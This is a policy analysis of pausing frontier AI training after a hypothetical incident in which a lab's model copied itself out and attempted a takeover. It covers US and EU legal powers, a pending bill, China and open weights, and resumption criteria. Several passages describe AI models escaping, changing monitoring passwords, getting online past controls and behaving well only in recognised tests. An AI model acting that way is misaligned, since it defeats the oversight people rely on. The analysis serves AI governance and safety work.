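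**A clear culprit** helps politicians act, but mostly against the culprit. Arizona suspended only Uber, and California's lawsuit over the July attack names only OpenAI. A regulator who punishes one company can say that the problem is solved, and its competitors will agree, since they can keep working. Pausing B and C also seems unfair, because they did nothing wrong.

But even if a method that B also uses caused A's model to attempt a takeover, A can still be to blame for how far the attempt got. Using the invented figures from earlier, B should carry on only if investigators are more than 71% sure that A's own test set-up caused the behaviour. Seeing A's chief executive apologise to a Senate committee could satisfy the public long before investigators were that sure.

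When one company is clearly to blame for an incident, the best evidence of a wider problem would be a second case at a company with a better reputation. If B ran A's scenario on Tuesday afternoon, found that its own model also copied itself out and said so publicly, A's carelessness would no longer explain the behaviour. Politicians would then have a reason to stop D as well, and B's account would be more credible because B was losing money by giving it.

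## Government powers to order a pause

If politicians decided to stop D, officials could consider four orders: make A withdraw the model that copied itself out, forbid C from releasing its new model, halt B's half-finished training run, or stop all four American laboratories at once. In June 2026 the US government in effect forced one company to withdraw two models. No federal statute clearly lets the government halt training in the United States, or stop several companies because of an incident at one of them.

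| Power | Withdraw A's model | Block C's release | Stop B's training run | Stop A to D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes in practice, on disputed legal grounds | Probably, on the same grounds | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | One letter per company |
| Defense Production Act | No clear power | No clear power | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Emergency economic powers | Only dealings with foreigners | Only dealings with foreigners | Doubtful | Doubtful |
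| Consumer-protection law | Possibly, through a court | Possibly, through a court | Unlikely | One lawsuit per company |
| EU AI Act | Only in the EU, and only once on sale | Only in the EU | No | One company at a time |
| State laws on frontier AI | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes | Probably | One order per company |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that this covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

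The order came after another American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

Commerce had often sent "is-informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it needs a licence, to control chip sales to particular buyers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter. A law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies its two legal grounds:

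- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't have that power yet. The rule on military intelligence covers only certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

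On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it lasted 18 days. By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A court may never rule on that claim because the directive is no longer in effect.

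OpenAI accepted restrictions on GPT-5.6 without a comparable public order. Nolan reports that it delayed the full release and split access into tiers. Mayer Brown evidently describes the same release, though it doesn't name the company. It says the developer showed its models to the government and, at the government's request, offered them first to partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step". OpenAI may have complied without an order because Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks.

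Officials could use the same method against A within hours. But Commerce would have to find a foreign risk to justify its letter, because foreign access did not make A's model dangerous. That would be easier if the rented servers were abroad, and harder for B and C, whose models had not left their companies' servers. The letter would keep foreign researchers away from the model, which could badly slow a laboratory that employs many of them, but American staff could continue training it.

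### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the president could assign B's chips to other work. But Congress wrote the Act to ensure that goods are produced, and a judge might refuse to read it as a power to stop production.

The Act is more useful for finding out what companies are doing. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. PolicyRisk's *Delegations Adjusted for Faster Defense Act Emergency Responses* (2026) reports that since March 2026 the Commerce Secretary has been able to use the Act's powers independently. He might therefore be able to demand B's and D's training records in the first week.

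Emergency economic powers are poorly suited to ordering a pause. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A's model is a domestic threat. The president could more plausibly use the act to restrict foreign investment in D than to restrict D's training.

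Consumer-protection law covers products that harm their users, but A's model has no customers and B's is unfinished, so neither can injure a customer. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it could ask a court to take A's model off the market if the model had customers and was likely to injure them. In 2021, the agency reached a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete algorithms built from users' pictures.

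### How a court might treat an order to stop training

In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under his emergency economic powers. Federal judges blocked him, partly because the statute granting those powers exempts personal communications and informational material. But when Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025.

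An order to halt training would currently look more like the 2020 ban. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman had his Commerce Secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Halting training at several of the world's most valuable companies would surely qualify.

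The government would reply that courts usually defer to it on national security. The export-control statute also exempts the Commerce Department from most ordinary court review, so a challenger would have to show that the department had entirely exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An order limiting foreign access might survive that test, but an order to stop domestic training under the same statute probably would not.

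Even an unlawful order could last long enough to cover the four-week provisional stop in the invented case. A lower court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so after eight. But officials can't count on a court taking that long, and D would have little reason to obey an order that its lawyers expected to defeat.

### Europe and the American states

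The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those made by frontier laboratories.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code |
| 93 | Require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
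| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion for ignoring a recall. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not stop B's training run. It would also struggle to recall A's new model, which A had used only internally. It could act against models A already sells in Europe if they shared the flaw. But it would normally have to hear A's side first, which makes an order within days unlikely.

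The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules as well as report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois's SB 315 as a transparency bill too. A state could use these laws to fine A for hiding the incident, but not to order B to stop because of it.

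A state attorney general could still ask a judge for an order under general law, as California has done in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A judge can suspend an activity temporarily within days. But the state would have to show that the particular company was probably breaking the law, and it is not illegal to train a model in much the same way as the company whose model attempted the takeover.

### The White House accord

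On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

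None of the accord's reported terms commits a company to stop training. The auditors might help officials find out what happened at A, but nobody could use the accord to stop D. If D falsely claimed to follow it, the FTC might have a case for deception, but a case would take far longer than four weeks.

### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In a case like A's, this means a present or impending risk that the model will escape control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

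Officials could write a narrow order that bans unsupervised internal work, for example, but allows safety tests. Unless officials specified otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so A could not avoid it by retraining.

When there was no time for a hearing, the Secretary could issue a provisional order first. It would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Except to bring constitutional claims, companies could not go to court until there was a final order.

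The penalties are up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. Prison would be the stronger deterrent, because a laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in under two hours.

Section 8 would work well against A but would be harder to use against B. Each order must name a developer and a model and explain why that developer's work on the model is dangerous. Suppose B's model has a 26% chance of sharing the flaw, as in the earlier example, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on this scale before anyone fixes it. The Secretary might consider the overall risk of 2.6% serious enough, but B's lawyers would call it speculation. They could also argue that B's half-finished model isn't covered yet, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and is available or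 in use.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, objects that the government could act only once a catastrophe was imminent. It wants officials to have milder powers to make companies fix problems earlier. Such powers would help with B, whose danger is uncertain but easy to check.

The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using any other law to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another export-control letter for that reason, though it might still send one by citing a different danger, such as espionage.

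Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, and it was still a proposal at the start of December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only less strict state laws, whereas the original would block new state requirements on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports.

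Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which may help Trahan. But bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she would then have to reintroduce hers.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined what he thinks a federal law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which are both critical of him from opposite political sides, summarise his five principles:

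1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
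4. The 60-to-90-day wait before new models join AI research would become compulsory.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The power over training is new in the November proposal. In June, Anthropic's CEO had asked only for a law letting the government block or reverse releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. That law would not have stopped A's model. The November proposal would also set a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act, since officials would have to find only an unacceptable risk, not an imminent catastrophe.

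Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz wants federal law to replace stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Capture, political abuse and small developers

Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors, because the safety organisations that would supply evaluators have personal and financial ties to the company. Freedom Bunker reports a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He expects big laboratories with "armies of lawyers" to write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

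The FRONTIER Act tries to address regulatory capture by requiring auditors to prove that they are independent of the AI industry before they get a licence. Capture is a greater danger in permanent rules than in a four-week pause, which hurts the largest companies most. It becomes a danger again in a longer pause, because the leading company might welcome one that kept D behind it and would want to help write the test for restarting.

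Le Pogam also complains that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a strong objection because in June the Commerce Department acted in secret against one company, after a tip from another, and gave no public reasons. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

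Anthropic responded to the suspension by asking for a statute. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this request by requiring the Secretary to tell Congress about an order within three days and to bear the burden of proof at the hearing.

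A single political appointee, the Secretary, would still make the decision, and he would not have to publish a provisional order. He could therefore close a company he disliked for up to 45 days with little outside control. He could also abuse the power by failing to act, since the bill does not require him to use it. Under a president who dismisses warnings of catastrophe as a hoax, he might spare D if he favoured it. A law could reduce both risks by requiring an independent technical panel to check the facts within a few days, and requiring the Secretary to act if the panel confirmed them.

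The burden on small developers is the easiest problem to solve. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest auditing duties for companies with billions in revenue. Its power to stop a model has no revenue threshold, which is sensible, because the danger a model poses doesn't depend on the size of the company that owns it. But few small companies could afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

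### How an order would run

Suppose A tells the government about the incident on Tuesday, and B finds by Friday that its own model also copies itself out. The table compares this scenario under present law and under a law containing section 8 as introduced.

| | Present US law | With section 8 in force |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Officials ask the companies to stop. A, B and C restrict their newest models; D refuses | The same |
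| Wednesday | Commerce looks for a foreign risk that would justify an export-control letter to A | The Secretary serves a provisional order on A, effective at once |
| Friday | A receives the letter and withdraws its model from all users. D keeps training | After B's result, the Secretary serves separate orders on B, C and D. D stops and asks for a hearing |
| Second week | A customer sues over the letter. C may release its model if it changes its mind | D remains stopped while it waits. Congress has copies of all four orders |
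| Fourth week | Commerce may already have lifted the letter, as it did after 18 days in June | D can apply to have its order lifted if its model passes A's scenario, and must get an answer within 14 days |
| Sixth week | D has trained without interruption | D's order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a 90-day final order |

D could not shorten its stop much by asking for a hearing. If it asked on the day it received the order, the Secretary could take 30 days to decide and the order would last another seven, for a total of 37 days. The order would therefore cover the whole four-week provisional stop unless the Secretary decided early or ruled for D.

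Without B's result, the Secretary would have only A's incident and the similarity of the companies' methods as evidence against C and D, and might hesitate to claim an imminent catastrophe at either. A law designed for an industry-wide pause would let one finding about A support a four-week order against every American laboratory that trains its models in a similar way. D could end its order early by passing an independent evaluator's tests.

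Congress would have to include that clause before the incident, along with a list of the activities that would stop and the tests companies can take to restart. Even then, no American order could make E stop training in China.

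## Developers in China and openly released models

How much it would matter if E kept training depends on how far behind it was when the American companies stopped.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they compare different things. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months. He is judging overall ability, and he heads a company that competes with the Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many test scores into one index and estimates that open-weight models match the leading model's score about four months later. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking tasks and put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind.

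All three estimates are relevant to E because it is Chinese and releases its weights. The last two are not estimates for China, since American companies also release some open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models private.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Used up by four weeks | Used up by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Chinese and American models | At most 6 to 12 months | 8–15% | 25–49% |
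| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the best models, on a general index | About 4 months | 23% | 74% |
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the best models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | 13–23% | 42–74% |

Amodei's figure is an upper limit, so the true shares in his row could be higher. However, the table assumes that all American progress stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues. A pause like that would use up almost none of the lead.

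The table also assumes that E's progress doesn't depend on American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of its models' answers for training. If E trains on American models' answers in this way, a halt to American releases would slow E down too.

### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

Some opponents think that any pause would let China win. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On the figures above, a four-week stop would not give E the lead, but a complete six-month halt might. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough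 to believe it can catch up. A pause would make catching up more realistic and might encourage E to speed up.

E might have its own reason to pause, although the opponents assume it would want to carry on. If A's incident is public and E trains its models in much the same way, E would know that overtaking A would make it the first to run a more capable model that might try to take over its computers. The Chinese government has as much reason to fear that as the American government. E might still decide that A was careless, as D did, or suspect the Americans of exaggerating the danger to slow E down. A matching result from B's own model would make that suspicion harder to hold.

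Amodei rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. His concern about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a four-week halt.

Export controls would help protect the American lead during a pause. In November 2026 the US government tightened them to reduce smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecasts that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from renting overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, so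 perfect enforcement would remove almost two fifths of it. The new rules have reportedly already slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, and developers are turning to Chinese chips.

The controls also anger the government whose cooperation Amodei wants, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump still met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the new rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. It also notes that neither side announced a breakthrough. Talks and export controls have so far been compatible, though this may depend on the two presidents' good relationship.

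The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for an incident, to buy time and show China that it is serious. The government would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States can't do it alone.

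The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing almost three years later, in September 1961, and the three countries did not sign a treaty until 1963. Pausing first can give negotiators time, but it doesn't guarantee a deal before someone restarts. American negotiators on AI might have less than a year before E caught up, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

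A's incident would help the AI Futures Project's plan by giving China a reason of its own to negotiate. The first four weeks of the pause would do little harm even if the talks failed. But continuing for many months without China would be risky because the talks might fail, and B's and C's managers would want to see some progress first.

### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to set up a way to discuss an incident like A's. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place in September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further exchange by November. *Before the first AI crisis*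 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

The governments described the result differently. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China kept the older term, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, whereas Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

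Bessent has said that the US-China AI talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he added that the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

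The governments set the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place.

The threshold for an alert would decide whether China heard about A's weekend. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different ones:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects alerts when an agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. A's incident would probably qualify only if the model had broken into someone else's systems along the way.
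- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. A's incident would not qualify.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, which would cover it.

Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such law yet, so its government might learn of the incident at A from the press, at the same time as China. The channel would still be useful for confirming that the incident was real and passing on A's technical description. But the talks began as part of trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A tariff dispute could therefore close the channel when the companies needed it, unless the governments separated the channel from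 the trade negotiations.

### A draft treaty

One of the deals Lifland recommends already exists as a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

Members of the agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10^23. Smaller runs above 10^22 would be legal but monitored. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and below the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 calculations DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

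Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach the main limit, so a small hidden group could not easily break it. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what their owners used them for.

The coalition would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join and press them to reconsider. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, destroy them by force.

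Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could weaken the limits. The agreement would also be much harder to enforce against its two main members, China and the United States, than against small countries. Threatening to bomb a data centre might deter a country without powerful allies, but it would be extraordinarily dangerous against either of them. If China refuses to join, the coalition will lack the member it most needs and have no safe way to compel it.

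The draft could not help in the first weeks after A's incident, because governments would need many months to find and move the chips. They could adopt parts of it sooner, such as a list of the largest data centres.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

Even a treaty could not recall the models that E has already released. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Nobody knows how many copies exist. Anyone who has a copy can remove the model's safeguards or train it further without E's permission.

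Running a copy is harder than keeping one. A model of that size needs at least seven H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people use a hosting service instead. Hosts could stop running E's model and remove its download page within hours. This would cut off most ordinary users, but not a company or criminal group with its own server. Cloud companies could also look for customers using many chips to retrain the model, but someone with enough chips of their own could retrain it undetected.

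A pause can have the most effect on E's next release, because nobody outside E has those weights yet. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a law professor's opinion article in Caixin, proposes that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such checks matter most for open-weight models. Gulf News reports that China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. If those rules covered published weights, the Chinese government could use them to stop E from releasing a dangerous model abroad.

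Open-weight models also limit how long an American pause can keep a dangerous ability out of public hands. If Epoch's estimate holds, anyone could download a model as capable as A's about four months after A would have started selling its model. If the downloadable model shared the flaw, no company could withdraw it, so the investigators would need to find the cause and tell E before its release.

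### What laboratory E might do

One advantage of open weights after an incident is that outsiders can test them. On Tuesday afternoon B could download E's latest public model and run A's scenario on it without asking E. If the model copied itself out, B could publish the result, and E's engineers could repeat the test that night. Hosts would then have good reason to stop running the model, and E would have evidence about its own training that it could not dismiss as American propaganda.

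If the public model behaved well, E would probably carry on. Its next model might still have the flaw, but only E could test that model. B and C could complete their four-week stop even if E continued, since the stop would use up less than a quarter of the gap on any of the three estimates.

For a longer pause they would need something from E, and the easiest request is that E release no new weights until it has run A's scenario on them. Anyone can see whether E has published a model, so nobody would have to trust E or inspect its data centres. E could keep training and would lose only some publicity and customers. A promise to stop training would be worth more, but B and C could not verify it, and the two governments have barely begun to discuss verification.

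## Deciding when work may resume

B and C's four-week stop ends on a set date, even if nobody yet knows why A's model copied itself out. If investigators trace the attempt to a training practice, the companies that use it should stay stopped for longer, and somebody then has to decide when they may start again. Resumption criteria are the conditions that a company must meet before it restarts paused work. After a takeover attempt, a sensible list would run in this order:

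1. Investigators find the cause and reproduce the behaviour.
2. A remedy works on cases that its designers did not use.
3. The other laboratories check their own models.
4. Outsiders confirm the results.
5. Work restarts in stages.

### Finding the cause

A has found the cause when it can switch the behaviour on and off. Suppose its engineers suspect a reinforcement-learning step that rewarded the model for finishing jobs even when it bypassed an access control. They train two copies of an earlier saved version, one with the step and one without. If only the copy trained with the step escapes when they replay the weekend, the step probably caused the behaviour. If neither escapes, either A suspects the wrong step or the replay is unconvincing. Training involves some chance, so A would want to train several pairs.

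A would probably start with small models, because retraining a full-size one could take months. But a small model may not be capable enough to copy itself to outside servers even if it has the same tendency, so the absence of an attempt would be only weak evidence that the tendency is gone.

### Testing the remedy

If A drops the step and retrains its model, replaying the same weekend would not be enough, because the engineers have studied it so closely that they may have fixed only that case. In July 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards for a model that works on very long tasks by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had already misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. That was good evidence about known cases, but to learn about unknown ones, investigators would have to write new scenarios and keep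 them from A's engineers. If A failed a scenario and adjusted its model in response, investigators would need to write another.

Suppose the retrained model behaves well in 3,000 new runs. If its true failure rate is *p* per run, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the model could still fail in up to about one in a thousand runs. If A ran it a million times a day, it could fail up to about 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, A would need about 3 million runs without a failure. To lower it to one a year, A would need more than a billion.

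A failure here means an attempt to take control, which A's monitoring might stop. If the monitoring caught 99% of attempts, about 10 a day would get past it. That estimate assumes the model doesn't tamper with the monitoring, but A's model had changed the monitoring system's passwords.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI does not say how many runs there were. Even with no attempts in 100 runs, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it had already studied, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in new situations.

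These figures hold only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and some models notice when they are in a test. Suppose A's model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 300 of the 3,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper limit rises to about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, running more of them won't show A how it behaves at work.

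Reviewers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may suspect a test without writing that down. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work. A low threshold would help, unless developers met it by training models not to mention their suspicions.

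### Checks at the other laboratories

Once A has found the training step that caused the attempt, B can search its training records for the same step and run the new scenarios on its own models. This is much quicker than repeating A's investigation. B should run the scenarios even if it never used that step, because a different one could have taught its model the same habit.

Outside evaluators should then choose some of the scenarios, run them on the exact model that the company wants to use, and read the raw records, not just the company's summary. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September that outsiders must be able to examine the evidence behind decisions about AI development, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Yet three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, METR and Redwood had still not verified its fixes for the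 flaws found in their pilot review, The Straits Times reported.

### Restarting in stages

The restart should begin with work that gives a model the least access to the outside world. A model could go from isolated tests to training without internet access, then to monitored use by a few staff, then to normal internal use, and finally to release. Passing one stage would permit only the next, and another attempt to take control would return the model to isolated tests.

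OpenAI did some of this after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes reviewing paused jobs one by one and moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. The company also set a rule that would suit any restart. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

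### The conditions companies have stated

| Work | Stated condition | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, restarted 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | Partly: an inspector could test the isolation and alarms, but OpenAI gave no pass mark for alignment |
| OpenAI's frontier training, restarted 1 October | Security tests and repairs are complete, with better monitoring and shutdown systems | Mostly, with access to the network and test records |
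| Any frontier reinforcement-learning run, under OpenAI's proposal of 28 September | The developer has written structured safety documentation | Whether it exists, but not yet whether it is good enough |
| Passing a capability limit, under Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's memo of 30 November | The developer has shown sufficient safeguards | Not until someone sets the limits and defines "sufficient" |
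| Anthropic's next pretraining run, from January | Security and alignment work has progressed enough | The start date, but not what counts as enough |

The August condition shows why outside checks matter. OpenAI had designed its new controls so that no single compromised job or service could give a model unauthorised internet access. A research model got online through a configuration error 23 days after the large run restarted. The controls either did not cover that error or did not work as intended. An outside team paid to break them might have found the problem before the restart.

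OpenAI ran a tougher test in September, in which its own agents tried to break out. The Tribune reports that OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out routes that take effort or that the monitors would notice. The best check would be for an outsider to repeat the test with a stronger model.

The capability limits are further from being usable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki, whose proposal came eight days before the memo, did not say where the initial limit should be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text, where lower is better. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI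 measured these scores on its own internal code, so outsiders without it cannot reproduce them. An evaluator could avoid this problem by keeping a secret set of text and testing every laboratory's models on it.

Anthropic's condition is the hardest to check. METR's embedded staff could confirm that pretraining had not started early, and security testers could try to steal the parameters. But only Anthropic can judge whether it has made enough progress on alignment, because it has not said what result would make it extend the delay.

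### Safety cases for training

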